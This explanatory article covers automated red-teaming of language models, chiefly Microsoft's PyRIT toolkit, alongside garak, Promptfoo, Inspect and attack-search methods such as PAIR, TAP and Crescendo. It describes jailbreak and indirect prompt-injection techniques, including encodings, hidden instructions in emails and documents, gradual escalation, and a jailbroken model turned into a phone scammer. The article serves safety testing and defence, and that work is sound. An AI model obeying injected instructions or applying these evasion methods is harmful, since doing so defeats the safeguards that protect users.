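# Automated Red-Teaming of AI Models: PyRIT-Style Probing in Safety Evaluation Pipelines

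## What automated red-teaming is and how it differs from a benchmark

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, software does much of this work. It sends hostile messages, collects the responses and flags those that count as failures. A second AI model often writes the messages. Developers use the method on chatbots, assistants inside other products and the models that run both. PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is Microsoft's free, open-source software for automated red-teaming. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report that Microsoft's AI red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations.

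The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which specialists imitate an intruder. Some security researchers still hold AI testers to that standard. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls the imitation of real adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming.

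### Safeguards and attacks

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some of that text is hateful, private or dangerous, and nothing in the basic training stops the model from reproducing it, so developers train the model further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

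The result is a strong tendency to refuse certain requests, but not a guarantee. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical and experimental work for the claim that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. So developers add filters, separate programs that check what a user sends or what the model returns and block what looks harmful. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

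A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should prevent. It can be simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers laid the instructions over a picture.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material that the AI system will read. For example, a scammer might email someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages, and include hidden text telling the assistant to show a malicious link. The assistant may obey because it receives its owner's instructions and the scammer's email as one stream of text. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack. Defences have improved but are still far from reliable. The International AI Safety Report found that the success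 rates of prompt injection fell over time in 2025, but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts.

An automated test of such a system needs a target, an objective, an attacker model and a scorer. The target is the model or application under test, and the objective is the specific failure the tester wants to provoke. The attacker model writes the attacks, and each attempt, whether one message or a whole conversation, is called a probe. The scorer judges the results. It may be a simple rule (such as checking whether the reply contains the secret password), a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model with instructions on what to look for. PyRIT also has parts for rewriting probes, storing conversations and coordinating the whole process.

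### From crowdworkers to attacker models

Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for later work, one using people as the attackers and the other using a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers got a short list of example topics and were otherwise free. At every turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They collected 38,961 attacks, but some 50 of the workers produced about 80% of them. Among the models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no such trend.

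*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt at DeepMind to replace human question writers with a language model. One model, the attacker, writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier flags offensive answers. The attacker wrote half a million questions for a large chatbot, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for each offensive reply. This raised the rate above 40% but made the questions repetitive. 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often produced an offensive reply.

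In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that generative models are now routinely used to write attacks and to judge whether they worked. They add that this automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking.

### Benchmark, scan and open search

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model in the same way and score by the same standard, so that they can compare models. If one model gives harmful answers to 4% of the questions and another to 9%, the two rates at least come from the same questions.

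The third lesson in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper is that AI red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, and they give two reasons. First, benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already described, but a more capable model may introduce new ones. Second, harm depends on where a system is used. A model that helps with short stories poses less risk than the same model summarising patient records, though its benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

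The paper's example of a new kind of harm is persuasion. Microsoft's red team suspected that a leading model might be good at persuading people, so they jailbroke it, gave it a scammer's objective and a description of persuasion techniques, and connected it to software for recognising and producing speech. The result was a working automated phone scammer. A list of written questions would have been a poor way to discover this harm, because the danger came partly from what the testers connected to the model. Once a red team has described such a harm, others can write questions about it for later benchmarks. Red-teaming takes much more human effort than benchmarking, as the paper acknowledges. At Microsoft, teams other than the red team run the standard safety benchmarks.

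Ganguli and colleagues have some evidence that red-teaming and fixed tests can give different results. Anthropic had earlier tried a simple safety measure, placing sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's message, and it looked effective on fixed tests. But crowdworkers who were free to choose their own attacks found models with this protection not significantly harder to break than models with none. The two tests may not have measured quite the same thing, since part of the earlier evidence concerned toxic language, while the crowdworkers were deliberately allowed to pursue anything they thought harmful.

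An automated scan falls between a benchmark and an open search. It runs a stock of known attacks against a system at scale to see which still work. One example is garak, an open-source tool that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled on Nmap, a program that security staff use to find the machines and services on a network. Garak sends prompts to a system and analyses the replies, as Nmap does with packets of data. Each attack module targets one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts in a run. Other components vary the prompts by paraphrasing or encoding them, and detectors check the output for telltale words or pass it to a classifier. The final report lists the attacks with the most successes first.

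*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports one such scan, which used 35 garak attack variants in seven categories, with three samples of each per model. Seventeen of the 35 belong to one well-known family of role-playing jailbreaks, so a plain average over all the variants would depend heavily on how a model handles that family. A scan's results reflect the mix of attacks in its library, and the scan misses any attack the library lacks. Derczynski and colleagues themselves warn that a set plan makes an audit brittle and limits what it can cover.

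Red-teaming in the strict sense is an open-ended search. Testers choose each step based on the result of the last, and they may decide partway through that a behavior they had not anticipated counts as a failure. Microsoft's team poses not only as attackers but also as ordinary users, including people in distress who ask a chatbot for advice. The main result is a description of what can go wrong and how. Any percentage reported with it is hard to compare with another team's, because the other team will have searched elsewhere.

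### Two hard cases

Suppose a program holds a fixed list of harmful requests and sends each one to a target in plain English, then in Morse code, then in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. PyRIT and garak can both run tests like this. Such a test is a scan, because the target's replies don't change what the program sends next. If the tester also fixes the scorer and the settings and runs the same set against several systems, the scan becomes a benchmark for resistance to encodings. Its results can mislead. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can often decode Base64 where smaller ones cannot, so a small model may pass the encoded questions only because it cannot read them.

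An attacker model could work from a list of forbidden outcomes and rewrite its messages after each refusal. One of garak's modules comes close to this. It uses a model trained on conversations that had earlier led to failures, and it converses with the target to elicit, for instance, toxic language. Testers can't list these messages in advance, so this is more than a scan. But the choice of scorer still determines beforehand what can count as a failure. The attacker model used by Perez and colleagues came up with the invisibility questions without anyone planning them. Had the chatbot answered one with polite but dangerous medical advice, a classifier for offensiveness would probably have missed it. When the team looked for other failures, such as leaked training data or real telephone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own, people first had to think of each kind and arrange a way to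 detect it.

"Automated red-teaming" is the right label for this second case, though the search can only vary its methods, not the failure it is looking for. It can find new ways to cause a known failure, but someone has to read the conversations to notice a new kind.

Actual usage is much looser than this. *Reality Check* (2025) defines automated red-teaming as the automated generation of adversarial prompts or test cases, which arguably includes the Morse code example. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by contrast, treats red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that goes beyond manual or automated testing by technical people. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and found no agreement on purpose, method or what to disclose.

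People use the term "red-teaming" loosely partly because the same tools serve different purposes. *Weakest Link in the Chain* used garak to benchmark reasoning models against non-reasoning ones, although garak's makers argue that discovery should come before benchmarking. The term also carries prestige. A US executive order of 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order is no longer in force, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, but companies still like to announce that red-teamers have tested a product, because this reassures people. A reader can usually tell what kind of testing a company means by checking whether the testers fixed the questions, the attacks, the list of failures, or none of these before they started.

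### Counterfit and PyRIT

Microsoft began automating this work before chatbots were its main concern. In 2021 it released Counterfit, an open-source tool for testing the security of older AI systems, such as classifiers. It had started as a collection of scripts for attacking individual models, according to Help Net Security's *Counterfit*, and grew into a tool that replayed known techniques against many of the company's own services. ITPro's *Microsoft launches open source tool Counterfeit to prevent AI hacking* describes how a business could use it for scanning, in the sense above, by repeating the same attacks to set a baseline and then measure its progress as it fixed things.

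This approach suited generative systems poorly. The same input can produce different outputs, so a tester has to try an attack several times. Testers must also look for offensive or false content as well as security holes, and the architecture of these products varies widely. When Microsoft's red team began testing generative systems in 2022, it wrote new one-off scripts and added features as each operation required them. Microsoft released the resulting tool publicly as PyRIT on 22 February 2024. According to the announcement, the team used it to test one of the company's Copilot assistants, generating several thousand malicious prompts and scoring the replies in hours instead of weeks. This claim concerns speed and does not establish how many of the flagged replies were real failures.

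Lopez Munoz and colleagues present PyRIT as a tool for investigating novel risks, finding new jailbreaks and running benchmarks. Which of these activities a given PyRIT run belongs to therefore depends on which parts of the tool the operator connects and who reads the output.

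## The parts of a PyRIT run

A PyRIT run uses up to six kinds of component: datasets, attacks, converters, targets, scorers and memory. Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks because an operator can swap one and keep the others. In the simplest case, an attack takes a prompt from a dataset, runs it through any converters and sends it to a target. A scorer then judges the reply, and memory stores the exchange.

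Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a chatbot that the security company Lakera runs as an online game. Gandalf has instructions to keep a password secret, and players try to persuade it to reveal the password. The game has ten increasingly difficult levels. The password only unlocks the next level, so obtaining it is harmless, but PyRIT handles this objective the same way as a dangerous one.

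### Datasets

A dataset supplies the starting material for an attack. This can be an objective, a finished prompt or a template, which is text with a gap for PyRIT to fill. Many known jailbreaks are templates. An operator can combine 20 templates with 50 objectives to generate 1,000 different prompts.

Version 0.10 of PyRIT separates objectives from prompts, which early versions did not. Microsoft's *Releases* illustrates the difference with an offensive joke. A plain request for the joke states the objective, and a sad story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes is one of many prompts that might achieve it. For Gandalf, the objective is to obtain the password, and the attacker model writes the prompts.

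The separation also helps with scoring. A scorer given only the grandmother story may judge whether the reply was comforting, but if it is also given the objective, it can check whether the reply contains an offensive joke.

Operators can write their own datasets or load published ones. Version 0.10 added datasets on medical safety, fairness in medical answers and topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, among others.

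### Attacks

The attack runs the other components. The operator gives it an objective, a target, converters, a scorer and, if it needs one, an attacker model. The attack returns a result that records the outcome and the conversation that led to it.

The 2024 paper called this component an orchestrator. PyRIT 0.10 replaced orchestrators with "executors", a broader group that includes attacks, tools for generating prompts and a separate workflow for indirect prompt injection. Older scripts and tutorials still use the earlier name.

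Lopez Munoz and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the attacker model against Gandalf. The attack gives GPT-4o the objective, prompts it for a message, and sends the message to Gandalf. After each reply from Gandalf, the attack either stops or prompts GPT-4o to try again.

### Converters

A converter rewrites a message before it reaches the target. It can also change the type of content, turning text into speech, a picture, a PDF or a QR code. Some converters follow a fixed rule, such as Morse code or a simple cipher, and need almost no compute. Others use a language model to translate the text, change its tone or restate it as a mathematics problem, which adds a model call each time.

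Operators can stack converters, and the order matters. If PyRIT translates a request into Welsh and then encodes it in Base64, a capable target can decode the text and recover the Welsh. If the encoding comes first, the translator receives a string of letters and digits that isn't in any language.

Newer versions of PyRIT can also apply a converter to only part of a message. An operator might translate the first half of a request and leave the rest in English, or disguise only the words that a filter is likely to look for. One image converter produces a picture that shows harmless content on a light background and the attack on a dark one. This tests whether the model detects the same content that the person checking the picture sees.

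The Gandalf objective does not need a converter, so PyRIT can omit that step or use a converter that returns its input unchanged. The rest of the attack stays the same either way. To test whether Gandalf's password is as hard to extract in Welsh as in English, a tester could add a translation converter and run the attack again.

### Targets

In PyRIT's code, a "target" is anything that can receive a prompt. The system under test, the attacker model, and any model that a converter or scorer uses are all targets. Most targets return a reply.

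Indirect prompt injection shows why PyRIT defines a target so broadly. To test an assistant that reads stored documents, PyRIT first uploads a document containing hidden instructions to a storage account, then sends the assistant an ordinary request that leads it to read the document. The storage account doesn't respond to prompts, but it is also a target because the attack has to pass through it.

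Microsoft's *API Reference* lists other types of target that reach chat models through their providers' interfaces, web applications through an automated browser, and most other services through plain web requests, as well as one for Gandalf. The choice of target affects what a result means, because connecting PyRIT directly to a language model tests that model's own refusals, while connecting it to the finished product also tests the product's filters and the instructions its developers gave the model.

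PyRIT must also distinguish a blocked message from a technical fault, though the two can look alike. If a filter stops a probe, a defence has worked and the results should include the block, but if the network fails, the tester has learned nothing and should resend the probe. Before version 0.8, PyRIT recognised blocks by Microsoft Azure's content filter under one error code but not under a second, so some users' runs produced errors.

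### Scorers

A scorer takes a response, often with the objective, and returns either a true/false verdict or a number between 0 and 1. Another scorer can turn the number into a verdict by applying a threshold, and another can combine several verdicts into one. Most scorers evaluate a single response, but one evaluates the whole conversation, which matters when a target reveals something harmful across several responses, none of which is alarming by itself.

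Lopez Munoz and colleagues used a true/false scorer to decide whether Gandalf had revealed the password. The result also determines when the attack stops, so a false positive ends it early and reports a success that never happened, while a false negative keeps it running after it has succeeded. PyRIT's library also includes a scorer written specifically for Gandalf.

### Memory

Memory is a database of messages, scores, dataset entries and results. An operator can keep it on one computer or share it with a team through Microsoft's cloud. During a run, the attack uses it to look up what has already happened. When GPT-4o writes its third message to Gandalf, for instance, it can take account of the first two and their replies. If a run is interrupted, PyRIT uses the same records to resume it.

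For every message, memory keeps both the original text and the converted text sent to the target. Someone who judges the reply needs the original to know what the probe was meant to elicit. One converter, for example, reduces each word to its first letter, and nobody could reliably work out the request from those letters alone. A developer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the exact text that caused it. Converting the original again will not always produce that text, because a converter that uses a language model may choose different wording each time. Another converter inserts invisible spaces between characters, so its output looks identical to the original on a screen.

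The consultancy Rubinlake warns in *PyRIT Assess* that the database can itself be dangerous, because it stores harmful prompts and responses and possibly data that the target leaked. Rubinlake advises teams to keep runs and transcripts in an isolated environment and control who can see them.

### Four levels out of ten

A conversation with Gandalf runs as a loop, and no person writes or chooses the messages while it runs. GPT-4o writes an opening message and Gandalf answers. If the scorer finds no password in the reply, GPT-4o reads the earlier turns and writes another message. For example, it might stop asking for the password directly and ask for a hint. The loop ends when the scorer finds a password or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

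The attack got through levels 1 to 4. Lopez Munoz and colleagues fairly describe this as a proof of concept, since it shows that the components work together and that one language model can get another to reveal a secret without a person writing the messages.

The result doesn't show how reliably this happens, which would take many runs at each level. It also doesn't show why the attacker stopped at level 4. The later defences may have been too strong, GPT-4o may have stopped producing new approaches, or the conversations may have been too short. To find out, a tester could change one component at a time, perhaps starting with a newer attacker model. The result dates from 2024, so it doesn't establish the limit of what attacker models can do now.

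Gandalf is also unusually easy to score, because a player can check the password by entering it into the game. No such check exists for whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous. Success at Gandalf shows that a toolkit's attack loop works, but scoring the game requires a much simpler judgment than scoring most safety tests.

### Single messages and conversations

PyRIT's simplest attack sends each prepared message once and scores the reply. Since no message depends on an earlier answer, PyRIT can send them in bulk. Role-play templates work this way, as do "many-shot" jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Multi-turn attacks use the target's replies to decide what to send next. PyRIT includes several published multi-turn methods, among them Crescendo, PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning.

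A multi-turn attack can require many more model calls than sending each objective once. Suppose a tester has 100 objectives and uses a language model as the scorer. If PyRIT sends each objective once, it makes 100 calls to the target and 100 to the scorer, or 200 in total. A basic multi-turn attack makes three calls per turn, one each to the attacker model, the target and the scorer. With a limit of five turns, the total can reach 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 calls.

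The actual number of calls depends on how well the target resists. If half the conversations succeed on the second turn and the rest run to the limit, the attack makes 50 × 2 × 3 = 300 calls for the first group and 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 for the second, or 1,050 in all. The same attack therefore takes more calls as developers improve the target's defences.

The difference is even larger than the number of calls suggests, because PyRIT usually has to resend the earlier conversation to a chat model with each new message. On the first turn the target receives one message. On the second it receives three: the first message, its own reply and the new message. By the fifth turn it receives nine. Over all five turns it processes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 messages, compared with five if the tester had sent five unrelated ones. For *n* turns the total is *n*², so doubling the length of a conversation roughly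 quadruples the amount of text the target processes.

Bulk submission makes sense as a first pass. When it released PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) said automation could do the red team's routine tasks and identify risky areas that needed more attention. Single messages take few resources and can do much of both. The team can save longer conversations for areas where the first pass found something, or where the target refuses everything so easily that the results aren't informative.

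### From toolkit to scanner

In 2024 an operator had to choose the components and connect them in Python, usually in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. PyRIT still allows this, but it now also has scenarios, which are packaged tests with the attacks, datasets and scorer already chosen. Microsoft's *Scenarios*, written before version 1.0, lists ten, covering subjects such as malware, scams, leaked data and the treatment of users in a mental health crisis. One compares attacker models instead of the systems they attack. Another reproduces garak's encoding test, using the same material by default.

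Scenarios make it easy to start a large run. One scenario draws up to four objectives from each of seven datasets, on subjects including hate, violence and misinformation, for a total of up to 28. If an operator selects all ten of its attack techniques, PyRIT carries out up to 280 attacks, many of them conversations with several turns. An adaptive version tries at most three techniques on each objective, which limits the run to 84 attacks. It mostly picks the technique that has worked best so far and occasionally tries another at random.

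Most scenarios also send every objective to the target once with no converter or disguise, as a baseline for interpreting the other results. If the target answers an undisguised harmful request, its answer to a Morse code version is little evidence that the encoding made a difference. The jailbreak scenario omits the baseline unless the operator asks for it.

The default settings use only four objectives per dataset, which suits a quick check. One changed answer moves a technique's result on a dataset by 25 percentage points. Operators can raise the limit or supply their own data, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of objectives.

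Long runs often fail partway through, for example when a provider limits the number of requests. According to Microsoft's documentation, an operator can stop a scenario, change its settings (for example, switch the scorer to a different model) and continue. But if the new model is stricter than the old one, the final percentage combines two standards of failure, and a reader who sees only that percentage will not know.

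Operators start scenarios from the command line with PyRIT's scanner. Its first version, in PyRIT 0.7, could send only single messages. Version 0.8 added most of the multi-turn attacks, though Microsoft still considered the scanner experimental. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* now describes it as the main way to run security assessments. One command, `pyrit_scan`, runs a whole test automatically and suits repeated checks during software development. A second, `pyrit_shell`, opens an interactive session where the operator can adjust settings and compare runs.

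People who prefer to attack a system by hand can use CoPyRIT, a graphical interface that runs in a web browser. They can set up targets and converters, run attacks and look through earlier results, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)*. CoPyRIT replaces two more limited tools, one for scoring responses by hand and one for reviewing each prompt before PyRIT sent it.

Rubinlake reports that version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September. Version 1.0.0 added techniques from garak and introduced registries, central lists from which a run can pick its attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers by name. It also renamed some central concepts, dropped the old interfaces and changed the structure of memory, so teams have to migrate scripts and stored results from earlier versions. By early December 2026, PyRIT's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software,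 listed version 1.2.1. The page refers readers to a newer paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, for the toolkit's design principles.

The library has grown along with these features. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, counts more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies, but it describes PyRIT as building blocks that a team must still assemble into a testing pipeline. Rubinlake says that choosing objectives, targets and scorers takes security expertise. Scenarios spare the operator much of the programming, but someone still has to decide whether a scenario's objectives fit the product.

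Microsoft has built other tools on PyRIT. Microsoft (2025) describes an AI Red Teaming Agent that runs PyRIT's attacks in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026) reports on RAMPART, which engineers use to write tests for AI agents as they build them.

### Garak, Promptfoo and Inspect

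PyRIT differs from its best-known open-source alternatives mainly in how much the user has to specify. Garak, NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner for language models (Aracan, 2026, *Red team your AI model with garak*), requires the least. The user only has to name a model and pick attacks from garak's library. This is quicker than assembling a PyRIT attack, but it leaves less room to design a test around one product. PyRIT's scenarios have reduced this difference.

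Promptfoo users list test cases and the models to run them on in a configuration file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). A developer can store this file with the application's code and rerun the tests after every change. PyRIT's Python components take more work to set up, but they make it easier to create an attack that no one has packaged yet.

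Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026). OpenAI therefore controls a tool that people may use to test the models it sells, as Microsoft does with PyRIT. Both tools are open source, so outsiders can inspect and change the code, but the owners still decide which attacks to add to the official versions.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a scorer and a "solver", which sets out how the model under test will work on each task, for example by using tools or checking its own answer. The dataset and scorer have direct counterparts in PyRIT. The main difference is that a solver describes the behaviour of the system under test, while a PyRIT attack describes the behaviour of its opponent. Inspect is therefore well suited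 to measuring whether a model can complete a task, and PyRIT to finding out whether someone can push it into doing what it should refuse. A tester can also write an attack in Inspect or a benchmark in PyRIT, but has to build more of it from scratch.

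## How an attacker model searches for failures

An attacker model that rewrites its messages after each refusal is searching for one that works. It can't try every possible message and doesn't know in advance where the target is weak, so it can only use the target's replies to guide its search. Each message to the target is a query, which takes time and usually costs money, so testers limit the number. Search methods differ mainly in how they use the queries they are allowed.

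### The basic loop

Most attacks of this kind are variations on one loop:

```
history = empty
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    probe = attacker(objective, history)    # propose or revise
    reply = target(probe)                   # send
    score = scorer(objective, reply)        # score
    if score reaches the threshold:
        stop and report the probe           # failure found
    add probe, reply and score to history
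report "no failure found within the budget"
```

On the first pass, the attacker has only the objective and its general instructions, which often include examples of tricks people have used before. On later passes, it can also compare its earlier prompts with the target's responses. If a run ends without finding a failure, a larger query budget or a better attacker might still have found one.

Besides ending the search, the scores guide the attacker's next attempt. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested how much that guidance matters. The researchers kept the attacker model fixed, swapped the model that judged replies during the attack, and had a separate judge assess every reply afterwards. Over 25 attempts per objective, the share of objectives with at least one success hardly varied with the choice of judge. A better judge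 helped only when the researchers had to pick the most promising prompt for each objective. So a weaker scorer may be good enough during the search if a more reliable one checks all the replies later. However, the experiment used a method that never discards a line of attack. A poor judge could do more damage in methods that use the scores to decide what to abandon.

### Revising, branching and escalating

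PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) stays close to the basic loop. The attacker writes a message, reads the reply and its score, and writes a new version. PyRIT groups PAIR with its multi-turn attacks because the attacker works in rounds. In the original method, however, each version starts a new conversation with the target, so the target has no record of the attempts it has already refused.

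PAIR is designed to succeed within about twenty queries, or about 60 model calls at three per round. The attacker can get stuck within that budget. If it settles early on a fictional framing that the target always refuses, it may spend the remaining calls refining the story. Testers can run several lines of revision in parallel, but they share the budget, and no line uses the others' results.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, explores several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Suppose it is working on three messages. The attacker writes four revisions of each, for 12 candidates in all. Before TAP sends them to the target, another model checks whether each one still pursues the objective, since the attacker can easily drift into a request that the target will answer because it is harmless. If four have drifted, TAP discards them and sends the other eight. The scorer rates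 the eight replies, and TAP keeps the three messages with the best scores for the next round.

That round uses 12 attacker calls, 12 relevance checks, 8 queries to the target and 8 scorer calls, or 40 calls in total. TAP makes five calls per target query here, compared with three for PAIR. TAP also searches less deeply, since a budget of 24 queries lets PAIR revise one message 23 times but gives TAP only three rounds at this rate. TAP's extra calls are worthwhile if the target limits how many queries it accepts, or if the tester doesn't know which approach will work. If the first idea was nearly right, PAIR may succeed sooner by revising it.

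Crescendo spreads the attack over a single conversation. It opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more in each message, often by referring to something the target has just written. Language models tend to continue a conversation in the same direction, so a target may agree to a small step when it would have refused the full request. If it does refuse, the attack can delete that exchange from the conversation history and try a different step. Filters that check one message at a time have trouble detecting the attack because no single message needs to look alarming. The drawback is that inputs grow longer, since each turn resends the conversation so far.

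Panfilov and colleagues compared these methods on the same query budget, along with PAP, which uses human persuasion techniques. TAP and PAIR did better overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better against the more robust targets. The researchers attribute Crescendo's strong original results to its attacker, GPT-4, which was highly capable for its time. A 2026 test by the security company Dreadnode, reported in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, found a different order. Crescendo took an average of 9.4 trials per goal, and TAP took 25.4. The two studies used different attackers and targets, and neither ranking is likely to hold for every pair of models.

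### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, the attacker model doesn't change. It gets better during a run only because its prompt includes more history, and it starts the next objective from scratch. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model to make messages like the successful ones more probable. Training takes many queries, so most of the computation happens before the test. The trained attacker can then produce probes with little computation.

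An attacker model can get stuck repeating one kind of attack. Perez and colleagues' attacker asked question after question about invisibility because it had found one reliable weakness and earned no extra reward for finding another. Later researchers added a reward for novelty, which compares each new message with the attacker's earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that such rewards encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

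*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel et al., 2024), from OpenAI, divides the problem into two steps. First, a language model generates a varied list of goals, each paired with criteria for judging whether an attack has achieved it. One harmless example of a goal is to get an AI system to persuade its user to exercise every day. The attacker then trains on these goals. Because each goal has its own criteria, the attacker can't earn rewards on all of them by repeating one trick.

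This varies the attacks from one goal to the next, but an attacker could still use one style of message for each goal. So the attacker also writes several attacks in sequence and receives more reward when a new one differs from the earlier ones. It is still rewarded for success, because an attacker rewarded only for novelty could write nonsense. OpenAI has since trained attackers against its own deployed products.

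A trained attacker may also work well only against the model it was trained on. Panfilov and colleagues cite research showing that such attackers often do poorly against newer targets. A developer who releases a new model every few months may have to keep retraining the attacker, whereas PAIR can start on a new target immediately.

### Choosing which technique to try

Statisticians call the problem of choosing which technique to try next a bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. A tester with ten techniques could run all of them on every objective, but would waste much of the effort on techniques that rarely work on the target. If the tester instead commits to the first technique that succeeds, one lucky result could decide the whole run.

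PyRIT's adaptive scenario, added in 2026, chooses techniques using a simple rule called epsilon-greedy. With a small probability, epsilon, it picks a technique at random. Otherwise, it picks the one with the best record so far. According to Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios*, epsilon is 0.2 by default, and PyRIT moves on to the next objective as soon as a technique succeeds.

*FEAT text adaptive scenario* (hannahwestra25, 2026), a feature proposal for PyRIT, estimates each technique's success rate as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of attempts. An untried technique gets an estimate of 1, the highest possible value, so PyRIT tries every technique early.

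Suppose PyRIT tries role play, translation and many-shot prompting once each, and only role play succeeds. Role play's estimate is now (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, while the other two each have (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. For the next attempt, PyRIT picks the technique with the highest estimate with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks one of the three at random. Role play's chance of being picked is therefore 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 87%, and the other two have about a 7% chance each.

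If role play then fails, its estimate falls to 2/3, which is still ahead of the others. A second failure lowers it to 2/4, level with them. With ten techniques, random picks give each technique other than the leader only a 2% chance at each choice, so a good technique that failed on its first attempt may not be tried again for a long time unless the leader starts failing too.

A reviewer at Microsoft pointed out that the first version learned only from the current run, although PyRIT's memory might hold thousands of earlier results. The revised version reads success rates from memory and picks the techniques for each objective in advance.

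A sample run in Microsoft's documentation used two techniques on seven objectives. Role play succeeded in five of seven attempts and context compliance in one of seven. PyRIT tried context compliance first on six of the seven objectives and made 14 attempts in all, the same number as running both techniques on every objective. It would have needed only nine if it had always started with role play. PyRIT probably fixed the order before the run produced any results to learn from. Results stored from earlier runs would help it choose a better order, as long as they came from a similar target.

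Even when it works well, this kind of selection is better for finding failures than for comparing techniques, because techniques with poor early results get few attempts. It also depends on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer wrongly marks harmless role-play stories as successes, PyRIT will use role play in more of its attempts.

### Agents that plan the whole assessment

An epsilon-greedy selector picks from a list that someone has prepared, but an agent can also do the preparation. Dreadnode's agent takes a request in ordinary language and chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers. It then builds and runs the test and sorts the results by severity. The operator can ask it to try another attack or to focus on areas where earlier attacks partly succeeded.

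Dreadnode tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. One operator supplied 68 goals, covering harmful content and bias, and wrote no code. The agent ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials, in about three hours. It used TAP, Crescendo and a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, either alone or with transformations from a set of four that included translation and role play. The study reports an attack success rate of 85%.

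The study's own breakdown suggests a success rate lower than 85%. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) led to full jailbreaks, 20 to partial ones, and 253 to refusals. The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings", 152 of which have low severity scores. The other 421 match the total number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that are counted as refusals elsewhere in the study. Without them, the rate is about 62%.

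The rates for individual methods are also hard to interpret. The study gives 100% for Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and 96% for TAP. If these were shares of the same 674 attacks, the overall rate could not be as low as 85%. They may instead be the percentage of goals on which each method succeeded at least once.

Even a 62% rate would show that Scout had serious weaknesses, but Scout is a mid-size model that Meta released in April 2025, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The agent used three of its 45 attacks and only a handful of transformations, and a full assessment would take days, according to the study. One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The study comes from Dreadnode, which offers the agent on its own platform and didn't compare the agent's choices with an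 expert's. Dreadnode cites the three-hour run to support its claim that it reduced weeks of work to hours, but it didn't time anyone doing the same assessment by hand.

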